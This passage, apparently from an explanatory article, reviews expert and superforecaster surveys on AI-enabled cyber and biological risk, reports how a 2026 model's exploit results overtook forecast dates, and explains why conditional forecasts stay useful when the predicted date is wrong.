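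None of these estimates makes much allowance for defence. The factor model explicitly excludes AI's benefits to defence, though defenders could use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti expect AI of this kind to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after its release, while users are still installing fixes, and are unsure about the longer term. The median respondent in each group thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would lower the risk compared with an unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

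### The dates that came too soon

The survey also asked when AI would reach the level in the uplift scenario. The median expert expected 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, according to the report's summary. (A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the first wave.)

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, a few months after the survey closed. Mythos turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative.

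Halstead and Righetti do not conclude that AI has reached the uplift level. None of the Mythos exploits that Anthropic had described had all four features of an elite exploit. The closest was an attack on the FreeBSD operating system, which runs on too few machines to qualify. Anthropic's own specialists obtained these results with large computing budgets, whereas the scenario is about moderately skilled hackers. When Halstead and Righetti were writing, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it "difficult to rule out" that such a version would meet their definition.

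A similar survey on biological risk had missed in the same direction a year earlier. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that, in early 2026, AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

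Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' two estimates are consistent with their mistake about the date. The 0.3% was their overall estimate for 2028, which allowed for the possibility that AI would reach this level in time. If they had thought that more than 20% likely, the 1.5% alone would have put the overall estimate above 0.3%, since a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%. So the low overall estimate partly reflected a belief that the capability was years away. Once o3 had passed the test, 0.3% was out of date by the experts' own reasoning, and 1.5% better summarized what they believed.

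### Why a conditional forecast can survive a wrong date

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else happens first. It is one part of an overall forecast:

overall chance = chance of the capability × chance of harm with it + chance of no capability × chance of harm without it

The superforecasters put the risk of a $10 billion worm at 15% with the uplift and about 5% without it. Someone who thinks the capability has a 10% chance of arriving in time should put the overall risk at 6%. If that chance rises to 90%, the overall risk becomes 14%, but the 15% and 5% estimates can stay the same. A company can therefore decide in advance what it would do at a 15% risk and act when the capability arrives, even if everyone it consulted was wrong about the year.

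The worm survey asked about damage in 2026 if the capability existed at the end of 2025, although respondents did not expect it until about 2030. If they had been right, the forecast would have been less useful, because the software, defences and attackers would all have changed by then.

A conditional forecast applies only if its conditions hold. The uplift scenario involves AI that anyone can download without safeguards, while Anthropic at first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, so neither the experts' 41% nor the superforecasters' 15% applies to that situation. Conditions also made a large difference in the epidemic study. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

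Missing the date is also some reason to doubt the rest of a forecast, because people who misjudged how fast AI would improve may also have misjudged the effects of that improvement. A later randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work allowed a partial check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants with only the internet would succeed at three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Forecasters had expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a demanding test, but they greatly overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help people in a laboratory. After seeing the results, most slightly lowered their estimates for 2028.

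That evidence is a good reason to revise a conditional forecast because it concerns the link between the capability and the harm, whereas a missed date on its own mainly changes the weights.

The two studies also chose different kinds of conditions. The virology test measures a model directly, so the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, could report within months that the condition had been met. But the trial showed that a high score on the test does not mean a person will succeed in a laboratory. The worm survey's condition is much closer to the harm, since it concerns what real hackers can do with AI. Checking it would require a study in which many moderately skilled hackers spend three months trying to develop dangerous exploits, and Halstead and Righetti cite no such study. AI could therefore already have met the condition without anyone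 having measured it.
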